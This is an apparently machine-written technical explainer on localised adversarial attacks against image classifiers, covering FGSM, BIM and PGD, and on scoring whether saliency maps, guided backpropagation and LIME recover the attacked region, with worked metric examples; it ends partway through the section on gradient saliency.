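# Can saliency maps, guided backpropagation and LIME reveal which part of an image was adversarially changed?

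## Adversarial perturbations and explanation methods

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "flower" or "wolf spider". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. A person can learn almost nothing from reading those weights about why the network classified a particular photograph as a flower. Saliency maps, guided backpropagation and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are well-known explanation methods, which are meant to mark the parts of a picture that mattered for the prediction. Their output usually looks informative, but it is hard to check because the pixels the network actually used are normally unknown.

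*Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer, 2019) proposes testing explanation methods on images where the cause of the network's error is known. Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a network predict the wrong class while the image looks the same to a person. If all the changes are inside one region, that region is by construction the cause of the error, and an explanation of the error should highlight it. An experiment can then measure whether saliency maps, guided backpropagation and LIME do so.

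### From pixels to class scores

A digital picture is an array of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in total. A convolutional network passes this array through a stack of layers, and each layer slides a set of small filters across the array it receives. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The sum then goes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max(x, 0), so 2.3 stays 2.3 and −0.7 becomes 0. Without this step, the stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum of the pixels.

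One of the small networks in Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), *Striving for Simplicity*, turns a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels into ten scores, one per class. It first applies two layers of 96 filters, each filter 3 by 3. A pooling step then shrinks the array by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Two layers of 192 filters and another pooling step follow. The last layers reduce every remaining position to ten numbers, one per class, and the network averages these over the final 6 by 6 grid to get the scores for the whole image.

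These raw class scores are called logits. They can be any real number, and the softmax function converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worked with logits rather than probabilities because the probability of a class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

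The derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel value measures how fast the logit changes when that one value changes and all the rest stay put. If the derivative is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. The gradient is the full list of these derivatives, one for every pixel value, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list in a single pass from the logit back through the layers to the image. At each ReLU the rule is short. If the input to the ReLU was positive, the gradient passes through unchanged; otherwise it becomes zero. (Guided backpropagation gets its name from a change to this rule.)

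Simonyan and colleagues described the gradient as a linear approximation of the network. Near a given image x, the logit is approximately w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixels in which the weights w are the logit's derivatives. This holds only near x because a larger change to the image switches some ReLUs on and others off, which changes the derivatives.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that a network misclassifies it while a person still sees the original class. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change r to an image x, measured by Euclidean length, that would make the network assign x + r to a chosen label while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. Finding an exact solution is infeasible for a deep network, so they approximated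 it with a numerical optimiser. The paper shows altered images that look ordinary but were all classified as ostriches by AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs).

Poor image quality does not explain this. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues compared their perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but accuracy was still 51%.

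An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the predicted class at all, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the prediction becomes a chosen wrong class, called the target class. The difference is considerable on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, because an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Göpfert and colleagues used targeted attacks.

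### One step, then many

The optimiser of 2013 was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x, y))

Here J(x, y) is the loss, which training minimizes. For these classifiers it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to class y, so it is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is written ∇J. The attacker computes this gradient for the original class with one backward pass through the network, keeps only the signs, and moves each pixel value up or down by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. No pixel value moves by more than ε, a limit called a max-norm or ℓ∞ constraint.

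Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score to explain why such a small step matters. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have average magnitude m, then moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

As an invented example, suppose that each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image has a weight of magnitude 0.01. The score is the target class's logit minus the original class's logit, and it starts at −4, which means that the network gives the original class about 55 times the probability of the target. Each pixel value then moves by one grey level out of 255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in the direction that raises the score. A single pixel value contributes only 0.01/255,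 or about 0.00004, but all of them together contribute 5.9. This raises the score to +1.9 and makes the target class nearly seven times as probable as the original. If the same steps are taken in random directions, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.015. An attacker who can change only a tenth of the pixels needs steps ten times as large for the same effect, which is one reason why confining an attack to a region matters.

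The sum is exact for a linear score but only an illustration for a deep network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked trained networks directly and found that an image and its FGSM counterpart do not lie in the same linear piece of the function, and that the function bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still works on deep networks. With ε = 0.1 on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Goodfellow and colleagues drove a convolutional network to an error rate of 87.15%, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

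To aim the step at a target class, the attacker replaces the original class with the target and flips the sign: x′ = x − ε·sign(∇J(x, target)). This lowers the loss for the target class, which raises its probability.

Since the slopes change as the image moves, an attacker does better to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues called this the Basic Iterative Method (BIM):

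xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇J(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. In their experiments, α was one grey level, and their rule gave 20 steps for ε = 16. The targeted version again uses the target class and a minus sign.

Kurakin and colleagues ran the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google. Even at the smallest ε, the single-step method halved the share of correct top predictions. Larger values of ε made it only slightly more effective until ε passed 32, and by ε = 128 people could not recognise the pictures either, so they no longer count as adversarial examples in the sense used here. The iterated methods make finer changes and fool the network more often. In later experiments the researchers kept ε at 16 or below, because people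 see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. None of the methods is guaranteed to work on a given image, although *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same three researchers, reports that the iterated targeted attack caused a misclassification in more than 99% of cases.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a more general form of nearly the same procedure. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) defined a set of allowed perturbations, took gradient-sign steps to increase the loss, and after each step projected the image back to the nearest point in the set. For a max-norm limit, this projection is clipping. They also started from random points within the set. For a handful of test images, they restarted PGD 100,000 times each and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which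 suggests that an attacker who relies on gradients would gain little from a more sophisticated search. The experimenter can choose any set, including one that allows changes only within a single region.

Mądry and colleagues built their attack partly to defend against it, by training networks on the perturbed images. This adversarial training helps but has not removed the problem. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four of the stronger adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Their accuracy is 71.0% to 79.7% on clean images, but 42.2% to 62.3% under a strong standard suite of attacks with ε = 4/255. The defence also reduces accuracy on clean images. In the *VanillaBench* comparison (2026), the most robust models scored 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points lower on these images than the median conventionally trained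 model.

### Explainers and attribution maps

An explainer is a method for finding which parts of an input mattered for a trained network's prediction. Such methods are called post-hoc because they are applied after training and do not change the network, and local because they explain the prediction for a single input rather than the network's general behaviour. For an image, an explainer produces an attribution map, which gives each pixel or segment an importance value.

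Gradient saliency, introduced by Simonyan and colleagues, measures a pixel's importance by the size of the class logit's derivative with respect to that pixel. Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues, changes this calculation by setting negative signals to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which hides random sets of image segments, records the network's responses, and fits a linear model that assigns each segment a weight.

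LIME divides an image into superpixels, which are connected groups of similar pixels, and shows or hides each one as a whole, such as a petal or a patch of sky. Any standard segmentation algorithm can supply the superpixels. A superpixel map is therefore much coarser than a gradient map, and its edges depend on a segmentation algorithm that is independent of the network.

Different explainers often give different answers for the same prediction. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5, where 1 means identical orderings. They argue that much of this disagreement is not error. Their example is a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Relative to a baseline where both inputs are 0, each gets half the credit for the output.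 Relative to a baseline where the first is 1 and the second is 0, the second gets all of it. Both attributions are correct for the baseline they use.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the network used, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warned that researchers often conflate the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Its example is a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the program made the forecast.

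They advise against testing faithfulness by having people rate the explanations, since anyone who could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one would already understand the network. They also advise against using human labels of what ought to matter, because a network may be wrong for reasons that no person would think of, and an explanation has to cover those cases too.

That leaves indirect tests, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. A common test hides the parts of an image that the explainer ranked highest and records how far the network's confidence falls. The result depends on how those parts are hidden. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran this test on a classifier of breast MRI scans, using a score where lower is better.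 When they painted the patches black, the best explainer scored 0.346, barely better than the 0.355 for a random ordering. When they instead removed the patches from the network's internal computation, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. The black patches were probably so unlike any real scan that they disrupted the network's predictions wherever they were placed.

An attacked image can be used to test an explainer without a human rater or a black square. The correct answer is a record of which pixels the attacker was allowed to change, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a flower looks like. However, that answer concerns how the attacked image differs from the clean one, and none of the three explainers receives the clean image. Göpfert and colleagues also acknowledge that the unchanged pixels still affect the prediction and may support the target class, so an explainer that marks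 some of them is not necessarily wrong.

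## Attacking one region and measuring the overlap

An ordinary iterative attack changes pixels all over an image, so there is no particular region for an explainer to identify. With a localised attack, which is confined to one region, the experimenter can compare the pixels that an explainer marks with the pixels that the attack was free to change. The experiment is simple to run, but it is harder to choose a score for the comparison, and harder still to decide whether a good explanation should mark the whole region and nothing else.

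### Freezing the rest of the image

Göpfert and colleagues first ran a segmentation algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels by colour. It does not identify objects, so a region may be a whole blossom, part of one, or a stretch of background. They attacked the ten largest regions in each photograph one at a time, always with "wolf spider" as the target class. A single photograph could therefore yield up to ten adversarial examples with the same wrong class but a different attacked region. An explainer that always marked the most conspicuous object, whatever the network was doing, would be right about only one of them.

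To confine the attack, the experimenter adds a mask M to the targeted iterative attack. The mask is an array of the same shape as the image, with 1 at every pixel in the chosen region and 0 everywhere else:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − α·M ⊙ sign(∇J(xₜ, target)))

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) showed in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces L_p Norms of Adversarial Examples* that this multiplication alone turns a standard attack into a localised one. At each step, the mask discards the part of the update outside the region. The gradient inside the region still depends on the frozen pixels, so the attack finds a perturbation that works in these particular surroundings, including any evidence for the target class they already contain.

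The loop ends when the network predicts the target class or the attack stops making progress. Göpfert and colleagues discarded failed attempts, which leaves a selected sample. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) mapped how often a visible patch fools a network at each position in an image and found systematic hot and cold spots. Visible patches are cruder than small perturbations, but success probably depends on position for both. If so, the remaining test images over-represent regions to which the network is sensitive.

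The choice of target class matters too. Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, drew a random wrong class for each image instead of using one class throughout. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, so that a dog becomes, say, an aeroplane. A dissimilar target class is useful for testing explainers because the clean image probably contains little evidence for it, so more of the evidence has to come from the attacked region.

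Finally, the experimenter generates the explanation for the target class. A correct map for the original class, "flower", should mark the petals that the network still recognizes, so it would not test whether the method can find the altered region.

### What confinement costs

If a linear score has weights of equal size everywhere, an attack confined to a sixth of the pixels needs steps six times as large to change the score by the same amount, which makes the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation about 2.4 times as great. Real networks are easier to attack in one region than this suggests. Ozbulak and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs and kept the perturbations that also fooled a second network. For attacks computed on AlexNet that also fooled ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, restricting the changes to the central sixth of the image raised the average largest pixel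 change from 0.05 to 0.11, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), but lowered the average Euclidean length from 6.39 to 5.33.

The fall makes sense because the centre of an ImageNet photograph usually contains the object, while an attack without a mask puts much of its perturbation in corners and background, where it achieves little. Location made a large difference. When about the same number of pixels formed a frame around the edge, the largest change averaged 0.20 and the length 10.1. When the pixels were scattered at random, the averages were 0.13 and 7.41. Individual results varied, and in 43% of cases the localised example's largest change was smaller than that of its unlocalised counterpart.

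Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, measured how attacks change as the region shrinks. They attacked 50 images on Inception v3, the network that Göpfert and colleagues also used, with central masks of four sizes. Within a limit of 250 steps, PGD succeeded on every image without a mask and on 36% with the smallest mask, where it needed about 24 times as many steps. The average change over the whole image fell by 70%, but the range between the most negative and most positive change grew by 289%. The success rate fell less, from 82% to 72%, for the Carlini & Wagner (C&W) attack, which minimises the perturbation's Euclidean length and the classification loss together.

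Reddy and Gujral describe their smallest mask setting, 0.25, as the fraction of active pixels, but their results point to a smaller area. Single-step FGSM moves every permitted pixel by the same amount, so the average change over the image should shrink in proportion to the masked area, and it shrank by 93.7%. That fits a square with a quarter of the image's side length, which has a sixteenth of its area. The difficult case is therefore an attack on about 6% of the image, and an automatically segmented region can easily be that small.

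Some evidence also suggests that colour-based segments are sensible places to attack. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses only the network's predictions. It reverses the perturbation over one superpixel at a time and keeps the reversal if the loss rises. Of the shapes compared, compact areas of even colour gave the highest success rates. Over 19 ImageNet models, the method beat its best rival by an average of 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps. The finished perturbation covers the whole image, so this is not a localised attack in the sense used here.

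### Causing a change and supporting a score

Regions other than the one that changed the prediction may also support the new class, as in this invented example with four regions. The score is again the target class's logit minus the original class's, so a positive total means that the target class has the higher logit. Each region contributes a fixed amount, and the attack is allowed to change only region D.

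| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | −2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| After the attack | −2 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Change | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 |

Only D caused the change of class, but C also supports the new class, as it did before the attack. Without C's contribution the total would be 0, a tie, so the misclassification depends on C too. A faithful explanation of the attacked image therefore gives D the most credit and C some. If the regions are equal in size and the explainer marks both, the overlap measure counts half of the marked area as wrong.

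In a worse case, the contributions of A, B, C and D are −1, 0, +2 and −3 before the attack, and the attack raises D to 0. The total again goes from −2 to +1, entirely because of D. But the attack only removed evidence for the original class, so D now contributes nothing, and C is the only region that supports the target. An explainer that marks only C describes the attacked image perfectly but gets an overlap of zero.

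Attacks work partly by lowering the original class's logit. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, divided perturbations into groups of pixels that act together and checked whether each group did more to lower the original class's logit or to raise the target's. In normally trained networks, between 32% and 63% of the groups mainly lowered the original class's logit, depending on the network and the set of images. An explainer applied only to the target's logit cannot capture that part of the effect.

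Wang and colleagues had the clean image, so they could measure causes directly. They computed how much the score difference from the table rises when different subsets of the perturbed pixels are added to the clean image. Each pixel's share of the total rise is its Shapley value, which averages what the pixel adds over all the subsets it could join. An unattacked pixel has a Shapley value of zero, since adding a perturbation of zero has no effect.

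*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines the importance of a part of the input as the network's output on the full input minus its output with that part removed. In an attacked image, an experimenter can remove a region by restoring it to its clean state or by blanking it out so that it contributes nothing. Restoring gives D in the table an importance of 3 and C an importance of 0, while blanking gives D 3 and C 1. The attacked region is the correct answer when regions are restored, but LIME hides segments, which corresponds to blanking.

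Scoring explanations against outlines of objects raises a related problem. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) describes such outlines as a proxy, because a classifier may rely on an object's surroundings, and a faithful map of that classifier will then score badly. An unfaithful map can also score well. To avoid this problem, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used computer-generated scenes in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. The scenes show simple solids on a plain grey surface, so the background holds no information about the answer. The background of a photograph may hold such information. Göpfert and colleagues suggested that knowing how classes relate might help to build attacks in which pixels outside the region contribute less to the prediction, but said that ImageNet classifiers ignore these relations.

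### Perturbed pixels that do nothing

The region treated as the correct answer can also be too large. A sign step ignores the size of the derivative, so an attack changes many pixels that hardly affect the score. An explainer that leaves those pixels unmarked is correct.

To find out which parts of an image an attack needs, Wang and colleagues divided images into an 8 by 8 grid and ran attacks with different sets of squares frozen. A square is important if freezing it forces the attacker to make a larger perturbation elsewhere. When the attack limited the largest pixel change, as BIM does, the perturbation was usually spread evenly, but the importance was concentrated in certain squares. In one portrait, the noise covered the whole picture, but the important squares were mainly on the face. When the attack minimised the perturbation's Euclidean length, large perturbations tended to fall in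 the important squares.

They then compared the two kinds of attack on the same images, using an overlap score (1 means identical maps). The importance maps scored 0.68 to 0.76 and the maps of perturbation size only 0.47 to 0.67, although each figure comes from just ten images. So the size of a perturbation depends heavily on the attacker's constraint, while importance depends more on the network and the image. Pixels also work in combination, so two changes that do nothing alone may together help to fool the network, for instance by completing a curve.

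For these reasons, an explanation should be concentrated in the attacked region D but need not fill it. A map that marks a few patches inside D may be more faithful than one that covers D evenly.

### Jaccard index and Hamming likeness

Göpfert and colleagues nevertheless needed a number, and they used two. Let P be the set of pixels that the explainer marks, C the attacked region, and N the number of pixels in the image. The Jaccard index, which computer-vision researchers usually call intersection over union or IoU, is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either:

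J = |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|

The Hamming-based likeness is 1 minus the fraction of all pixels that belong to exactly one of the sets:

H = 1 − (|P ∪ C| − |P ∩ C|) / N

Both run from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match, but their values can differ greatly for the same explanation. The table below is for an image of 10,000 pixels, 500 of them in the attacked region.

| Explanation | Pixels marked | Of these, attacked | Jaccard index | Hamming likeness |
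|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 500 | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half right | 500 | 250 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Whole region and as much again | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Nothing marked | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Random pixels (on average) | 500 | 25 | 0.03 | 0.905 |

In the second row, the sets share 250 pixels and together cover 750, which gives the Jaccard index of 0.33. They disagree on 500 of the 10,000 pixels, 250 of each kind, so the likeness is 0.95. An empty explanation also has 500 disagreements and gets the same 0.95. Random marking gets 0.905, so nearly the whole scale is taken up by scores worse than random.

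This happens because an explainer gets the 9,500 unattacked pixels right by leaving them unmarked. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations on scoring image analysis, warns that the most frequent class dominates plain accuracy. One of its alternatives is balanced accuracy, the average of the fraction of attacked pixels marked and the fraction of unattacked pixels left unmarked. The empty and random explanations would both score 0.5, and the half-right one would score about 0.74.

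The Jaccard index ignores the pixels that neither set contains, so it doesn't have this problem, but it is sensitive to region size. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) illustrates how much a single pixel matters when the structure is small. An explanation that misses one pixel of a four-pixel region scores 0.75, while one that misses one pixel of a 500-pixel region scores 0.998. An average over regions of very different sizes therefore mixes scores that are not quite comparable.

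An explainer also scores higher on the Jaccard index if its map fills the region. Arras and colleagues objected to this when the region is an object's outline, since a network may rely on only part of the object, and they proposed two less strict scores. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total importance that falls inside the correct region. If the region contains K pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the map's K highest-valued pixels that lie inside it. The half-right explanation in the table has a rank accuracy of 0.5. The mass score suits patchy explanations best, because a map that puts all its importance on ten pixels inside the region still scores 1.

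### Equal sizes and mean ranks

The third row of the table suggests another difficulty. An explanation larger than the attacked region cannot reach a Jaccard index of 1. If it marks 2,000 pixels, including all 500 attacked ones, it scores 0.25, which is lower than the score of the half-right explanation with 500 pixels. If one explainer marked 500 pixels and another 2,000, their scores would partly measure how many pixels each marked.

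Göpfert and colleagues therefore compared explanations of equal size, using LIME to set the size. For each n from 1 to 20, they took the union of LIME's top n superpixels and counted its pixels. They then marked the same number of pixels for gradient saliency and guided backpropagation, starting with the most important. This is fair in that no explainer gains or loses by marking more pixels than the others, but the explanations can still differ in size from the attacked region. Once LIME's union covers the whole region, each further superpixel can only lower the index.

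When the number of marked pixels and the region are both fixed, the Jaccard index and the Hamming likeness depend only on the number of shared pixels, and both rise with it. The two scores therefore rank the explainers in the same order, apart from ties, so their agreement is not additional evidence for the ranking.

For their overall comparison, Göpfert and colleagues ranked the three explainers from 1 (best) to 3 on every explanation and averaged the ranks. This partly avoids the problem of regions having different sizes, because each ranking concerns a single region, but it ignores how far apart the scores are. Jaccard indices of 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05 produce the same ranks as 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, even though the best explainer in the second set is hardly better than chance. The twenty explanations of one image also overlap heavily, because each contains the one before it, so they are far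 from independent trials.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, showed that comparing two methods by mean rank can also give different results depending on which other methods are in the experiment. Suppose explainer X beats explainer Y on six images out of ten. Their mean ranks are 1.4 and 1.6, so X is ahead. If two more explainers are added that come last on those six images and finish between Y and X on the other four, X's mean rank worsens to 2.2 while Y's stays at 1.6, so Y is now ahead. Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two methods being compared, such as the sign test, which here counts six wins for X and four for Y.

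### Putting part of the perturbation back

Overlap scores treat every attacked pixel as equally important. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (Praher, Prinz and colleagues, 2021) instead tested what effect the marked parts of a perturbation have on the network. The images were spectrograms, which show the frequencies in a sound over time, and the network detected singing. The same method can be applied directly to photographs.

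The experimenter attacks the whole image and subtracts the clean image x from the attacked image x′ to get the perturbation. The explainer ranks the segments of x′. The experimenter then adds the perturbation back to the clean image, but only in the k segments that the explainer ranked highest:

x + Mₖ ⊙ (x′ − x)

Here Mₖ is 1 in the chosen segments and 0 elsewhere. The label-flip rate is the percentage of images for which the network's prediction changes from the original class.

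Suppose the score difference of a clean image is −2, and the perturbation in four segments adds 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. An explainer that chooses the first two segments raises the score difference to +0.5 and flips the label. One that chooses the first and third raises it only to 0, which is a tie. Choosing the fourth uses up one of the explainer's choices without changing the score, so an explainer no longer gets credit for selecting perturbed pixels that have no effect.

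Unattacked evidence is still a problem, because an explainer may rank a segment highly for already supporting the target class, and so use one of its k places on a segment whose perturbation may do little. The choice of k also matters a great deal, because including all the segments restores the full perturbation and flips every label. The segments must also be similar in size for a meaningful comparison. Hoedt and colleagues used k = 3 both with 16 equal rectangles and with superpixels, which averaged about 11 per image. Three segments cover 19% of the image with rectangles and about 27% with superpixels, so area alone may explain part of any difference between the two.

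An explainer can choose segments well and still have a low label-flip rate, because the attack optimised the perturbation as a whole and there may be images for which no three segments are enough to flip the label. With 16 segments there are only 560 possible sets of three, so an experimenter could try them all and report the share of images for which at least one set works. That share would be the highest rate any explainer could reach.

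Segment recovery comes closer to the original localised test. Praher and colleagues split the perturbation into segments and added only the k segments with the largest perturbation to the clean image. They kept the cases where this changed the prediction, then took LIME's top k segments and counted how many were among the perturbed ones. The perturbed segments have the same borders as LIME's, so LIME can in principle get a perfect score. Göpfert and colleagues had used different segmentations for the attack and for LIME, which made a perfect score almost impossible.

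With k = 1, the image that the network gets right and the one it gets wrong differ in only one segment, so the change in that segment certainly caused the error. The distinction between C and D remains, because an explainer may find stronger support for the new class elsewhere.

### Random choice and the largest perturbation

Each of these scores needs to be compared with a random baseline, which marks the same number of pixels or segments without using the network. In the 10,000-pixel example, the baseline's Jaccard index was about 0.03, so even a modest 0.15 is about five times the baseline. For segment recovery, the baseline depends strongly on k. With 16 segments, a single random guess finds a single perturbed segment 6% of the time. Partial recovery may be much less impressive than it sounds, because with three perturbed segments and three guesses, random choice finds at least one of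 them 49% of the time, though it finds all three only once in 560 attempts.

Random choice is a weak baseline, so Praher and colleagues, and later Hoedt and colleagues, added a magnitude baseline, which selects the k segments where the perturbation has the largest Euclidean norm. It uses no explainer, but it requires the perturbation itself, which explainers are not given and a user with a suspicious image would not have. This baseline shows what one can achieve using only the size of the changes.

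The baseline selects the segments where the perturbation has the greatest Euclidean length. Praher and colleagues did not treat it as the correct answer, because the largest part of a perturbation need not be the part that fools the network. How hard the baseline is to beat depends on the attack. If an attack has moved every pixel by about the same amount, the perturbation's length within a segment depends mainly on how many pixels the segment contains. The baseline then mostly chooses the largest segments, and its choice among equal rectangles is nearly arbitrary. A penalty on Euclidean length favors putting changes where they do the most to fool the network, which makes the baseline much harder to beat.

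Hoedt and colleagues attacked audio with a variant of the C&W attack that has such a penalty, and photographs with PGD, which limits only the largest change. Beating the baseline is therefore probably easier for an explainer on photographs than on audio.

### Why compact explanations score well

When an attack is confined to one segmented region, the correct answer is a single connected patch. LIME also marks connected patches, but gradient saliency assigns a separate value to every pixel, and its highest values are often scattered unevenly. Hoedt and colleagues argued that comparing sets of pixels may be unfair to such scattered maps.

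To see how large the effect can be, suppose the 10,000-pixel image is divided into 20 segments of 500 pixels, and one of them is the attacked region. Suppose also that a gradient map's 500 highest pixels always include 100 in the attacked segment, with the other 400 spread over the remaining 19, about 21 in each. Anyone looking at this map could pick out the attacked segment, because the marked pixels are nearly five times as dense there, but the map's Jaccard index is only 100/900, or 0.11.

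Suppose a second explainer marks one whole segment and is right a third of the time. Its Jaccard index is 1 when it is right and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.33. This is three times the gradient map's average, even though the second explainer marks the wrong segment in two out of three images. The gradient map would have the better mean rank, because it scores higher on those images.

To compare the explainers, Hoedt and colleagues averaged the pixel values of gradient-based maps within each of LIME's segments, so that each method supplied one number per segment. In the example above, the average would identify the attacked segment every time if the scattered high values dominate it. Hoedt and colleagues tried averaging the raw values, the absolute values and only the positive values, and chose absolute values because these gave the highest label-flip rates in preliminary trials. If half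 the pixels in a segment have a value of +0.5 and the other half −0.5, the raw values cancel out and the segment seems irrelevant, while the average of the absolute values is 0.5. However, with absolute values a segment can rank highly because its pixels count against the target class.

Tests with object outlines suggest that compact maps do have an advantage in scoring. In the pointing game, an explainer scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies on the object. A superpixel map has the same value throughout its top segment, so thousands of pixels may tie for the highest value, and a common implementation counts a hit if any one of them lies on the object. When *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead drew a single pixel at random from the top segment, LIME and KernelSHAP, another superpixel method, lost most of their advantage. The scores of the leading methods also moved closer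 together when every map was averaged over the same 16-by-16-pixel squares.

Blurring a pixel map can also help. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that Gaussian smoothing significantly improved how well two gradient-based methods located the relevant part of an image, particularly in networks without batch normalisation, which rescales values between layers. Smoothing combines the influence of neighbouring pixels and suppresses the noise in individual ones. It also spreads some importance across boundaries, which lowered the scores on a second test in the same paper.

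## Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency ranks pixels by the size of a class score's derivative. In the version of Simonyan and colleagues, the pixel in row i and column j of an attacked image x′ gets the importance

M(i, j) = max over c of |∂Sₜ/∂x(i, j, c)|, with the derivative taken at x′

Here Sₜ is the logit of the target class t, and c runs over the three colour channels.

Simonyan and colleagues expected pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, so they used the maps to find objects. Since the highest values may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they used the maps to choose sample pixels for a colour segmentation algorithm, which drew the outline. Pixels above the 95th percentile supplied samples of the object's colours, and pixels below the 30th supplied samples of the background. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge this procedure had an error rate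 of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from examples of object locations. The maps therefore contain information about where an object is. Whether they also show where an image was attacked depends on several choices implicit in the formula and on what a derivative measures.

### Class score, sign and colour

One could explain the target class's probability pₜ instead of its logit. The derivative then becomes

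∂pₜ/∂x = pₜ · (∂Sₜ/∂x − Σₖ pₖ ∂Sₖ/∂x)

where k runs over all the classes. The bracket subtracts a weighted average of every class's derivative from the target's own. The factor pₜ is the same for every pixel and does not affect their order. A pixel that matters only because it lowers the original class's logit therefore counts in a probability map but not in a logit map, which seems an advantage for explaining attacks.

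*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar result for Grad-CAM, a method that applies gradients to a late convolutional layer. In a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" highlighted the boxer, but the probability map did not. Logits have another weakness, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploited this by adding a number that depended on one corner of the network's last pooling layer, which badly distorted the logit-based Grad-CAM maps. Probabilities have a drawback too, because their derivatives are close to zero everywhere once pₜ is close to 1. The target's logit minus the original class's logit avoids both problems.

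The sign of the derivative can be hard to interpret. A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel raises the class score, and a negative one means that darkening it does. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, pointed out that the digits in a standard handwriting dataset are always white, so positive derivatives indicate support for a digit. But a ball may be darker or brighter than its background, and the sign depends on which. On ImageNet, they got clearer maps by using the absolute values of the derivatives.

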